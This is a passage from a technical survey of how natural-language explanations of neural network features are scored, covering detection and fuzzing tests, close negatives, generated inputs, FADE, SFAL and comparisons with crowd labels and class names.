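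| Explanation | Recall | Precision, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Precision, close negatives | Balanced accuracy, close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after a negated auxiliary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "stop" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The broad explanation ties with the exact one and beats the narrow one when the negatives are random, but it comes last when they are close. An automated pipeline that tests only on random negatives and keeps the highest-scoring explanation would therefore favour broad explanations.

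Random negatives are a weak test because language is so varied. Suppose "stop" makes up one token in 10,000. A random excerpt of 32 tokens then contains it about 0.3% of the time, and 100 random excerpts will usually not contain it at all. Paulo and colleagues say their own scores have this problem. Most of their features were active in under 0.1% of the data, so random negatives can't show whether a feature fires on a token everywhere or only in a certain context. Gao and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because the latents become sparser and more specific. A larger SAE might have separate latents for "don't stop", "bus stop" and "stop sign", and the explanation "the word 'stop'" could get a high score for all three.

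Fuzzing doesn't solve the problem either. In an activating text, the wrongly marked tokens are random words such as "music" or "please", which the broad explanation correctly rules out. The test would expose the error only if it marked a "stop" on which the feature was inactive.

EleutherAI describes simulation as biased toward recall for the same reason. The bias comes from the sample, though, and not from the correlation itself. If a feature is either on or off, and is off on nearly all tokens, the Pearson correlation is approximately

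r ≈ √(precision × recall)

which treats the two alike. In a simulation test with 20 excerpts of 32 tokens, the broad explanation would get r = 1.0 with random negatives and about 0.70 with close ones. If only one "stop" in twenty follows a negated auxiliary in ordinary text, its correlation over all text would be about √0.05, or 0.22. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes a similar case for computing the correlation over a whole dataset, on the grounds that it captures both kinds of error and needs no arbitrary cutoff between "active" and "inactive". The difficulty is cost, because somebody has to label every input for whether the explanation applies to it, and an image dataset may have 50,000 inputs.

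The "all and only" test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also checks for both errors. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons did badly on this stricter test, including those GPT-4 was most confident in.

### Where close negatives come from

It's easy to think of close negatives for the "stop" feature, but with millions of features, a program has to find them. EleutherAI looked for them among a feature's neighbours, the SAE latents whose directions in the network are most similar to its own. It used the texts that most activated the ten nearest neighbours as negatives in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, and it recovered as the neighbours became more distant.

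This probably exaggerates how bad the explanations were. Similar latents often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI didn't remove the texts on which the original feature was also active. Some of the supposed negatives were therefore positives, and a scorer with a perfect explanation would have been marked wrong for identifying them. In principle, one can easily fix this by running the network on each candidate text and discarding those that activate the feature.

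Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use sentence similarity to find close negatives. They report that such sentences are better at falsifying explanations, and that the test exposes biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. Their explainer also writes each explanation as a set of components, which allows for features with several meanings, and refines it over several rounds by searching through a tree of candidates. They find that both changes improve the explanations. In the "stop" example, a test that rewards precision would favor a revision that adds the missing condition.

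A test with close negatives can still miss errors if the negatives are all close in the same way. For example, the wrong explanation "any word directly after a negated auxiliary" gets a balanced accuracy of 1.0 when all the negatives are sentences about bus stops, because they contain no negated auxiliary and the scorer correctly rejects them. Catching this error requires negatives such as "don't worry". A good set of negatives should vary each part of the explanation separately. It should also include some random texts, to catch explanations that are wrong in unanticipated ways.

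The choice of activating texts matters too. One latent that Paulo and colleagues studied fires on words related to buffers, in the sense of zones and cushions, and also on "buff" and "Buffy". An explainer given only top activations described the general concept of a buffer. Across the whole activation range, that explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while one written from examples of all strengths scored 0.95 and 0.93. The difference would not have shown up in a test on top activations alone.

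### Testing on generated inputs

Instead of searching for texts that fit an explanation, researchers can have a generative model create them. *CoSy* does this for neurons in image networks:

1. Use the explanation as a prompt for a text-to-image model and generate a set of images.
2. Run the network on these images and on a control set of natural images, and average the neuron's activation over each image.
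3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The first of its two scores is an AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image does. The second is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

AUC depends only on the ranking, so a few extreme activations can't distort it, while MAD measures how far apart the two groups are.

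CoSy tests its method on output neurons, whose class names serve as known explanations. For the network ResNet18, correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and an average MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for randomly chosen names. CoSy also compares generated images with natural ones in four networks. Generated images of a class activated its output neuron slightly more than natural images did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. This supports using generated images for objects such as coffee mugs. It is weaker evidence for hidden neurons that respond to a texture or to the edge of a shape, which may be hard to generate alone.

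Such a test can also independently check labels that come from a neuron's strongest activations. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) average the vectors that CLIP, a model of images and text, computes for the image patches that most activate a neuron. They then label the neuron with the predefined concept whose vector is closest to that average. The neuron's response to a generated image of that concept is new evidence, because the image played no part in choosing the label.

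Generated inputs are good at revealing explanations that are too broad. If a model writes ten sentences containing "stop", most will be about bus stops and stop signs, which won't activate the feature. Generated inputs are poor at revealing explanations that are too narrow, because every sentence written for "'stop' after 'don't'" activates the feature. When EleutherAI had a language model write ten sentences from each explanation, a significant fraction of the explanations weren't precise enough for the model to write text that activated the feature. EleutherAI noted that the failures could also come from the model that wrote the sentences.

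### FADE's separate measures

A single score can't show whether an explanation is too broad or the feature has several meanings. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses four measures. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for explanations, later adopted all four.

Clarity is the text counterpart of CoSy's test. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the controls are a random sample of natural text. The score is the absolute Gini coefficient, which rescales the AUC so that guessing scores 0:

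clarity = | 2 · AUC − 1 |

Suppose a model writes ten sentences for "the word 'stop'", and the feature fires only on the two that happen to contain "don't stop". Against ten controls on which the feature is silent, the AUC is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.6, with ties counting as half, and clarity is 0.2. The absolute value gives credit to neurons that represent a concept by becoming less active.

To measure responsiveness, a language model rates natural texts from 0 to 2 for how clearly they express the explanation. Puri and colleagues drop the texts rated 1 and compute the same coefficient, comparing the texts rated 2 with those rated 0.

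Purity uses the same ratings but ranks the texts by activation and computes average precision:

AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

At each position j in the ranking, rⱼ is the share of all matching texts found so far, and pⱼ is the share of texts so far that match. Suppose the example feature also fired on "Chicago", with the two strongest activations coming from "Chicago" and the next two from "don't stop". If the explanation describes "stop" exactly and no other texts match, pⱼ is 1/3 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so purity is 0.42. The explanation is right about "stop" but leaves out "Chicago".

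The name "precision" can mislead here because purity uses the feature's activity to predict whether the explanation applies, which is the reverse of detection. Low purity therefore means that the feature fires strongly on texts the explanation doesn't cover, which would be low recall in a detection test.

For the fourth measure, faithfulness, researchers change the feature's activation and record the largest resulting increase in outputs that match the explanation. Faithfulness therefore belongs with tests that intervene on the network.

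One of Puri and colleagues' examples closely resembles the "stop" feature. A feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, so someone who looked only at natural text would have accepted the explanation. The texts that activated the feature contained "belt", and the sample presumably had few other uses of the word. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts doesn't usually produce the idiom.

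Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation on explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score did only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and did worse on purity. The explainer had been trained on explanations selected for their simulation scores, which they think optimized it for simulation but not for the other measures. Explanations from their own pipeline had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. This comparison is less convincing because they used FADE's results to refine their prompts. The low purity of explanations with high simulation scores is stronger evidence against relying on simulation alone, since it doesn't depend on their pipeline.

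An explanation unrelated to the feature gets a purity score, measured as average precision, close to the share of texts that match the explanation. The score is about 0.02 if 2% of the sample matches, but about 0.8 if 80% does. Puri and colleagues assume that concepts are rare in natural text, which would keep this baseline low, but very general explanations, such as "formal writing", can break the assumption.

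### SFAL: whether features with similar explanations behave alike

All of these tests need a model to read or write texts for every explanation. Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *SFAL* by comparing features with one another. They reason that two features with similar explanations should tend to fire in the same places.

For each feature, they make two ranked lists of other features. The first contains those whose explanations are most similar by sentence embedding. The second contains those that most often fire in the same 256-token stretch of text. The measure for the second list is the phi coefficient, the Pearson correlation for two yes-or-no variables:

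φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁• n₀• n•₁ n•₀)

Here n₁₁ counts the stretches in which both features are active, n₀₀ those in which neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those in which only one is. The terms under the root count the stretches in which each feature is active and those in which it is inactive. The SFAL score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the two lists agree, with more weight on the top places.

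Mercorio and colleagues applied this to SAEs with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B and 32,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. The computation took two hours on one GPU, while fuzzing scores for the Gemma latents alone cost about $100. Four experts looked at explanations next to the features' top activations, 20 from each of five layers, and rated each explanation's truthfulness and completeness. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the experts' average ratings. The SFAL ranges cover six versions with different text encoders or prompts.

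| | Gemma, Pearson | Gemma, Spearman | Llama, Pearson | Llama, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SFAL | 0.53–0.66 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.45–0.56 | 0.53–0.60 |

SFAL was ahead on most comparisons for Gemma and level or behind for Llama. The Gemma lead is somewhat uncertain because Mercorio and colleagues chose the explanations to cover the full range of SFAL scores. Spreading out one variable tends to raise its correlation with anything related to it, which gave SFAL an advantage over fuzzing. With about a hundred explanations, a gap of 0.07 in rank correlation could also easily be chance.

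"The word 'stop'" and the exact explanation would probably have nearly the same neighbours in an embedding space, so SFAL could hardly tell them apart. The experts couldn't have revealed this weakness, because they saw only top activations and no close negatives. A feature's score also depends on other features' explanations, so a good explanation will look bad if its neighbours are badly described. Mercorio and colleagues mention another failure, in which two features fire together but mean different things, such as a verb and its object.

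SFAL takes little compute at the sizes tested, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. An SAE with 16 million latents has a thousand times as many as the Gemma one, and so a million times as many pairs. At that size, SFAL would have to find neighbours without comparing every pair.

### What predictive scores assume

A low score can result from a bad explanation or a bad scorer. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower fuzzing and detection scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Scores from different scorers are therefore not comparable. In early fuzzing tests, EleutherAI found that the scorer was very poor at spotting wrongly marked tokens, even though these had been picked at random.

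Puri and colleagues measured how often other models agreed with GPT-4o's ratings of natural texts. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, gave a valid answer only 8.8% of the time. GPT-4o mini, which they used for most of their experiments, agreed on 93.4% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79.3% of those it rated 2. GPT-4o rated about 243,000 texts 0 and only about 20,000 texts 2, so GPT-4o mini disagreed on about 16,000 of the texts rated 0. Some of those would get a 1, which FADE discards, but any that got a 2 would count as matching the explanation without activating the feature, which would lower the feature's scores. GPT-4o's ratings can also be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee accuracy.

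The scores also depend on the sampled texts being representative of what the network normally processes. In the Gemma SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents never fired on their sample of web text, but only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the training data. A feature that fires rarely in the sample may get an explanation and a score based on only a handful of texts. In 32-token excerpts, neither the explainer nor the scorer can see a pattern that depends on the previous page. The same explanation can also get different scores on different samples. Even a high score is informative only if the scorer would have done worse without the explanation.

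Last, predictive scores assume that the explanation is about when the feature fires. Some features are easier to describe by what they make the network write. EleutherAI's example is a feature correctly explained as promoting gendered pronouns. To predict its activations from that explanation, the scorer would have to work out where the network is about to write "he" or "she", which is much harder than recognising a pattern in the text. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues' feature for words about reputation has a detection score of only 0.6. A low score for such a feature shows that an explanation in terms of inputs doesn't work well, not that the feature can't be explained.

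## Comparisons with human labels, class names and human ratings

For a small share of features, researchers can compare an explanation with a label from crowd workers or with the name of the class that an output neuron detects, or they can ask people to rate the explanation. Most of these comparisons use image networks, where a worker can look over a neuron's most strongly activating images in half a minute.

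### The MILAN annotations

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN and MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset of crowd labels it learned from. The labels cover seven networks. Six are versions of two classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet152) and an image generator (BigGAN), each trained separately on ImageNet, which sorts photographs by object, and Places365, which sorts them by scene. The seventh is a vision transformer trained without class labels.

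The researchers took each neuron's 15 top images, highlighted the regions where the neuron's activation was in the highest 1%, and asked workers to summarize everything inside those regions in one sentence. Workers needed at least 100 previously approved tasks and had to pick the best captions for two sample neurons before starting.

MILAN combines two models trained on these labels. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the image regions E with the text d. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d about any neuron at all. MILAN picks the description that maximizes

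log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that are rare overall, which gives "splashes of water" an advantage over "objects".

To test MILAN on an unfamiliar network, the researchers trained it on the workers' labels for the other networks, then used BERTScore to compare its descriptions of the held-out network's neurons with the workers' labels. They scored two older methods the same way. Network Dissection gives each neuron one concept from a fixed list by checking which labelled objects overlap with the neuron's activity. Compositional Explanations joins such concepts into formulas like "cat OR dog". The last column of the table shows how well the workers' labels for the same neuron matched each other.

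| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN | Workers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions resemble the workers' labels more than those labels resemble each other. Greater accuracy can't explain this, because the workers' labels are the standard. One likely cause is that MILAN learned the typical way of describing a neuron, while each worker adds details that the others leave out. MILAN's descriptions average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. The scoring may also favor MILAN by counting only the closest of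 a neuron's three labels, while averaging the workers' agreement over pairs.

Style also explains part of the gap between methods. MILAN was trained on descriptions by people who followed the same instructions as those who wrote the references. Compositional Explanations produces formulas, and the MILAN paper suggests that its more complex formulas and smaller vocabulary lowered its score. A formula can score 0.01 even if it describes the feature correctly.

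The labels do contain information about individual neurons, though. MILAN beat the captioning model alone on all four networks, and it differs from that model only in having a term that penalizes generic descriptions. If the workers' labels were pure noise, that term should have lowered the score. Even so, MILAN's descriptions are often vague. A worker described one BigGAN neuron as "sea life", while MILAN described it as "Similar color patterns". The researchers call the comparison a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable.

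### Class names of output neurons

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, proposed testing explanations on output neurons, where the class name serves as the correct answer. Their method, also called CLIP-Dissect, chooses each neuron's label from a list of candidate words. It uses CLIP to estimate how well each word fits each image in a set, then picks the word whose pattern of fit is most similar to the neuron's activations on those images. They scored each label by its cosine similarity to the class name, using CLIP's text encoder and all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet), an encoder for comparing sentences.

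Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, used the same test for Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and added BERTScore. DnD captions a neuron's top images with an image-to-text model and has GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize the captions into five candidate descriptions. It then generates ten images from each candidate, runs them through the network, and compares the candidates by how strongly their images activate the neuron and how closely those images resemble the original top images.

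The table combines the two studies' results for the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Possible labels | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Fixed concept list | 0.6929 | 0.2952 | – |
| MILAN | Any text | 0.7080 | 0.2788 | 0.8206 |
| DnD | Any text | 0.7598 | 0.4588 | 0.8286 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 | – |
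| CLIP-Dissect | The ImageNet class names | 0.9902 | 0.9746 | – |

CLIP-Dissect is nearly perfect when the class names are on its list, which turns the task into multiple choice, so Bai and colleagues excluded methods with a fixed list from their comparison. But CLIP-Dissect also scores higher than DnD when it chooses from 20,000 common English words, many of which are not class names.

DnD scores higher than MILAN on all three measures, by 0.18 on mpnet but only 0.008 on BERTScore. Bai and colleagues don't name the encoder behind their BERTScores or give a random-pair baseline, so the absolute values are hard to interpret. They look like raw scores. If they come from the default English encoder, whose baseline is about 0.83, rescaling turns MILAN's 0.8206 into −0.06 and DnD's 0.8286 into −0.01. Taken literally, the rescaled scores would mean that neither method's descriptions resemble the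 correct class names any more than one random web sentence resembles another.

That is hard to believe of DnD, given its mpnet score. The baseline is more likely the problem, because it comes from pairs of full sentences, while a class name is only a word or two. We can't tell whether 0.8286 is good without the scores that descriptions get against the names of *other* classes.

CLIP cosine has a similar problem. In another of Oikarinen and Weng's experiments, on a network trained on Places365, Network Dissection gave the exact class name for 43.82% of the neurons tested, and its average CLIP cosine was 0.8887. Exact names have a cosine of 1, so the other labels must have averaged about 0.8. Some of those were presumably nearly right, but an exact label still scores only about 0.2 higher than the average inexact one.

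The measures can also rank versions of the same method differently. Bai and colleagues replaced the language model inside DnD and tested each version on 26 output neurons.

| Language model in DnD | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.6377 | 0.1403 | 0.8172 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.7607 | 0.4506 | 0.8340 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.7407 | 0.4726 | 0.8105 |

The paper describes both replacements as better on all metrics, but LLaMA2 scores highest on mpnet and lowest on BERTScore. The test is small, and something besides the choice of neurons probably differed, because DnD with GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 0.46 on mpnet across all 1,000 neurons. Even so, switching to LLaMA2 more than tripled the mpnet score and lowered the BERTScore.

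### A constant label that beats every method

Bai and colleagues also compared the methods with the MILAN annotations. They chose 103 neurons at random from the hidden layers of ResNet152, keeping only those they considered "reliable", meaning that the CLIP cosine similarity between two of the three human labels was above 0.81. A trivial baseline that labels every neuron "depictions" had the highest average of any method on all three measures.

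| Measure | Layer | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | DnD | "Depictions" | Workers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP cosine | 1 | 0.7441 | 0.7398 | 0.7454 | 0.7746 | 0.7643 |
| | 2 | 0.7627 | 0.7472 | 0.7872 | 0.7988 | 0.7976 |
| | 3 | 0.7893 | 0.7414 | 0.7858 | 0.7900 | 0.8026 |
| | 4 | 0.7739 | 0.7291 | 0.7825 | 0.7820 | 0.7845 |
| | **All** | 0.7698 | 0.7390 | 0.7766 | 0.7864 | 0.7884 |
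| mpnet cosine | 1 | 0.0801 | 0.1962 | 0.0950 | 0.2491 | 0.1124 |
| | 2 | 0.1143 | 0.1850 | 0.1075 | 0.2513 | 0.1167 |
| | 3 | 0.1462 | 0.2039 | 0.1160 | 0.2483 | 0.1279 |
| | 4 | 0.1973 | 0.1995 | 0.1132 | 0.2501 | 0.1252 |
| | **All** | 0.1391 | 0.1970 | 0.1089 | 0.2496 | 0.1215 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 0.8426 | 0.8282 | 0.8395 | 0.8513 | 0.8392 |
| | 2 | 0.8472 | 0.8348 | 0.8475 | 0.8597 | 0.8467 |
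| | 3 | 0.8519 | 0.8438 | 0.8519 | 0.8580 | 0.8490 |
| | 4 | 0.8456 | 0.8374 | 0.8539 | 0.8475 | 0.8501 |
| | **All** | 0.8472 | 0.8368 | 0.8489 | 0.8541 | 0.8482 |

On mpnet and BERTScore, "depictions" matches the human labels better than the labels match each other. Bai and colleagues blame noise and disagreement among the workers and conclude that the annotations shouldn't serve as ground truth for comparing methods.

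The geometry of embeddings suggests that careless workers aren't needed to produce this result. Give each human label a vector of length 1, and let r̄ be the average of all these vectors. A constant label with vector c has an average cosine of c·r̄ with the human labels. The best possible constant points in the same direction as r̄ and scores ‖r̄‖. With many neurons, the average cosine b between the labels of two *different* neurons is almost exactly ‖r̄‖², so the best constant scores √b. If a is the average cosine between two labels of the *same* neuron, the best constant beats a second human label whenever

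√b > a, or equivalently b > a²

For mpnet, a is about 0.12, so b only has to exceed 0.015. Labels of unrelated neurons will easily be that similar, since they are all short English phrases about pictures. The same would happen if every label were correct but each worker mentioned a different aspect of the images. BERTScore doesn't reduce a text to one vector, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but a generic label probably benefits similarly.

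The result is therefore strong evidence against averaging these similarity scores over these labels, and weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. The filter for reliable neurons was also lax. Its threshold was 0.81, and the word "depictions" has an average CLIP cosine of 0.79 with the human labels, so two labels could pass while being hardly more alike than either is to "depictions".

Layer 4 is the exception, where DnD beats the constant label by 0.0064 on BERTScore and by a negligible 0.0005 on CLIP cosine. The workers' labels may be more informative for this layer because it is closest to the output and its neurons tend to respond to objects that people can name. The result could also be chance, since each layer has about 26 neurons if the four layers are evenly represented.

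The three measures don't agree on the order of the real methods either. CLIP cosine and BERTScore both rank DnD first, MILAN second and CLIP-Dissect third, while mpnet reverses that order. DnD's lead over MILAN on BERTScore is only 0.0017. Bai and colleagues prefer CLIP cosine to mpnet for labels that a model writes freely, but these results can't justify that choice because the table doesn't show which order is right.

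BERTScores from different studies may not be comparable even when the labels come from the same dataset. The MILAN researchers reported an agreement of 0.21 between workers on this network. After rescaling with the default baseline, the 0.8482 in the table would be about 0.11, which is lower than the MILAN figure even though Bai and colleagues picked neurons on which workers agreed. The two studies sampled the layers differently and probably also used different encoders or settings.

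### What crowd raters preferred

Bai and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to rate the descriptions directly. Each worker saw the ten images that most activated a hidden neuron, with one description from each of four methods. The worker rated from 1 to 5 whether each description "accurately describes most of the above 10 images", and picked the best one. The study covered 800 neurons in ResNet-50 and 200 in ResNet-18, with three workers per neuron.

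| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Picked as best | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

None of the similarity measures produced this order of DnD, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN.

| Human standard | Neurons | Measure | Order of the three methods |
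|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 1,000 output neurons, ResNet-50 | CLIP and mpnet cosine | CLIP-Dissect, DnD, MILAN |
| Crowd labels | 103 hidden neurons, ResNet152 | CLIP cosine and BERTScore | DnD, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect |
| Crowd labels | 103 hidden neurons, ResNet152 | mpnet cosine | CLIP-Dissect, MILAN, DnD |
| Crowd ratings | 800 hidden neurons, ResNet-50 | Mean rating | DnD, CLIP-Dissect, MILAN |

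These differences don't prove any measure wrong, because the neurons differ too. CLIP-Dissect may really be better on output neurons, where one common word is often the right answer, and worse on hidden neurons that need a phrase. The studies also used different versions of MILAN. To find out which measure agrees best with people, someone would have to collect ratings and similarity scores for the same explanations.

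The ratings have their own bias toward DnD. DnD writes its descriptions from the images with the highest activation averaged over the whole image, and Bai and colleagues showed workers images selected the same way. MILAN's training labels describe images chosen by their peak activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such images would probably have suited MILAN better, and they say the comparison should be "taken with a grain of salt". They also discarded 27% of the responses because the worker's choice of best description wasn't among those the worker had rated highest.

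Image selection alone probably doesn't explain DnD's lead of almost a full point over MILAN, or why workers picked DnD about half the time. But the ratings show only how well a description fits ten strongly activating images. Workers saw no images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The rating question also doesn't ask whether a description is specific, so a worker could reasonably "strongly agree" that "depictions" describes most of the ten images. The question about the best description would be more likely to reveal that "depictions" is too vague.

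Bai and colleagues ran another test that a generic label can't pass. For each class in an image dataset on which ResNet-50 hadn't been trained, they found the layer-4 neuron whose description was closest to the class name. They then used AUC to measure how well that neuron's activation separated images of the class from other images.

| Dataset | MILAN | DnD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
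| CIFAR-100 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| Places365 | 0.650 | 0.709 |

If every neuron had the label "depictions", all of them would tie for every class. Bai and colleagues average the results of tied neurons, so the score would be that of an average neuron, presumably near 0.5. The test uses text similarity only to find a neuron, then uses human class labels to check whether the neuron behaves as described. This is one of the better uses of human labels here, although it doesn't cover neurons whose descriptions match no class.

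### Ratings of explanations of predictions

The ratings of DnD compare whole methods, so they can't show whether individual explanations with higher BERTScores also get higher ratings. Other studies have measured this by having people rate a different kind of explanation, a sentence that a model writes to justify its answer to a question.

*e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for questions about images, collected ratings for 3,566 such sentences from four models. Three workers judged each sentence. They first answered the question, and their rating counted only if they got it right. They then rated whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes" (1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). The table shows the Spearman (rank) correlation between the average rating and five of the ten automatic measures, each of which compares the sentence with a human-written explanation. BLEURT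 is a language model trained to predict human ratings of text.

| Measure | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

BERTScore had the highest correlation overall, but at 0.293 it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranks. METEOR did almost as well. The correlations were highest on VQA-X, which has simple questions about photographs, and lowest on VCR, which asks about film scenes and requires common sense. *e-ViL* suggests this is because there are more ways to explain an answer in VCR. If the question is whether a girl in a picture is happy, for example, one good explanation may point to her smile and another to the goal her team has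 just scored, and a similarity measure will penalize whichever one isn't the reference.

Two smaller studies from 2022 had similar results. *Chain of Explanation* had people rate 68 explanations of why a post is implicitly hateful. BERTScore, BLEURT and a third learned measure correlated better with the ratings of informativeness and clarity than the older measures did. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* found that BLEU and BERTScore matched human ratings of grammar well, but clearly differed from human ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. If that also holds for explanations of features, a high BERTScore may partly reflect fluent wording.

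More recent work still collects human judgments alongside automatic measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 people ranked 120 explanations of fact-checking decisions, covering 40 claims and three methods. They ranked the explanations separately on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. The researchers treat several of these criteria as distinct from the automatic measures with similar names. For example, their automatic coverage score counts overlap with passages chosen in advance, while people judged whether an explanation captured everything that mattered.

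These correlations can't be applied directly to feature explanations. Similarity to a reference could be more informative for features, because two correct explanations of a feature must at least pick out the same inputs, while a prediction may have several good justifications that share no content. But feature explanations are also shorter, and a single word such as "not" can decide whether they are right.

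### FIND: functions with a known description

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for human labels of unknown features by using features that the researchers built. The benchmark contains more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of neural networks, and the correct description of each is known because the researchers wrote the rule. Some functions transform numbers or strings. Others imitate a neuron that responds to a concept such as "plants and botany", or a polysemantic neuron that responds to either of two unrelated concepts. The system being tested can run a function on any inputs, but must describe what it does without seeing the code.

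Every function has a correct description, but Schwettmann and colleagues mostly score a description by the behaviour it implies rather than by its similarity to the correct text, so a description can score well however it is worded.

- **Numeric functions.** The system writes code for a function g to match the true function f. It succeeds if the average of (f(x) − g(x))² is less than a tenth of the average of f(x)², for x between −128 and 128.
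- **String functions.** The system's code must give exactly the same output as the true function on ten test inputs.
- **Descriptions in words.** A language model reads the description and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it. One pair comes from the true function and two come from other functions of the same type, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

The best system, an agent that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Schwettmann and colleagues found that descriptions from language models tend to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details.

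The scoring can miss such details too. Suppose a function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for South American countries, and a system describes it as "country to capital". If the test pair is Germany and Berlin, and the alternatives are Germany and Europe or ruby and red, the language model will pick the right pair and the incomplete description will pass. Only a South American test case would reveal the missing exception. Similarly, only "the bus stop is closed" reveals what is missing from the description "the word 'stop'".

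Numeric functions have the same weakness. If a function returns |x| everywhere except between 0 and 20, where it returns about 64, the description |x| has a relative error of only about 0.04, well under the limit of 0.1. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore also ask systems to identify any part of the input range where the function behaves differently.

Even a planted function may not follow its rule perfectly. The language model Vicuna-13B simulates the concept neurons by rating from 0 to 1 how strongly a word is associated with the concept. To check these ratings, the researchers collected ten words from people for each of 140 concepts. Vicuna's average rating was 0.85 for a concept's own words and 0.08 for words from other concepts. The separation is clear, but a system that describes what Vicuna actually does might occasionally be right where the official description is wrong.

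### Noise in crowd ratings

People can also help evaluate explanations without writing or rating them. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask workers whether the concept in an explanation is present in each image, then correlate the answers with the neuron's activations. Two obstacles are the cost of paying workers and the mistakes they make.

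One study estimated how often workers are wrong by choosing five ResNet-50 neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", and having nine workers label each of 300 images. The workers' answers disagreed with the dataset's labels about 13% of the time.

An error rate of 13% greatly lowers the correlation for a rare concept. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 50 images of lizards in a set of 50,000, and its explanation is "lizards". With one worker per image, about 44 images of lizards and 6,500 images without a lizard get a "yes". The perfect explanation then has a correlation of about 0.07 instead of 1. A majority vote among three workers raises it only to about 0.14.

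Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take the rarity of the concept into account. If p is the prior probability that an image contains the concept, η is the error rate, and k of m workers say "yes", the probability that the concept is present is

p(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [ p(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − p)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ]

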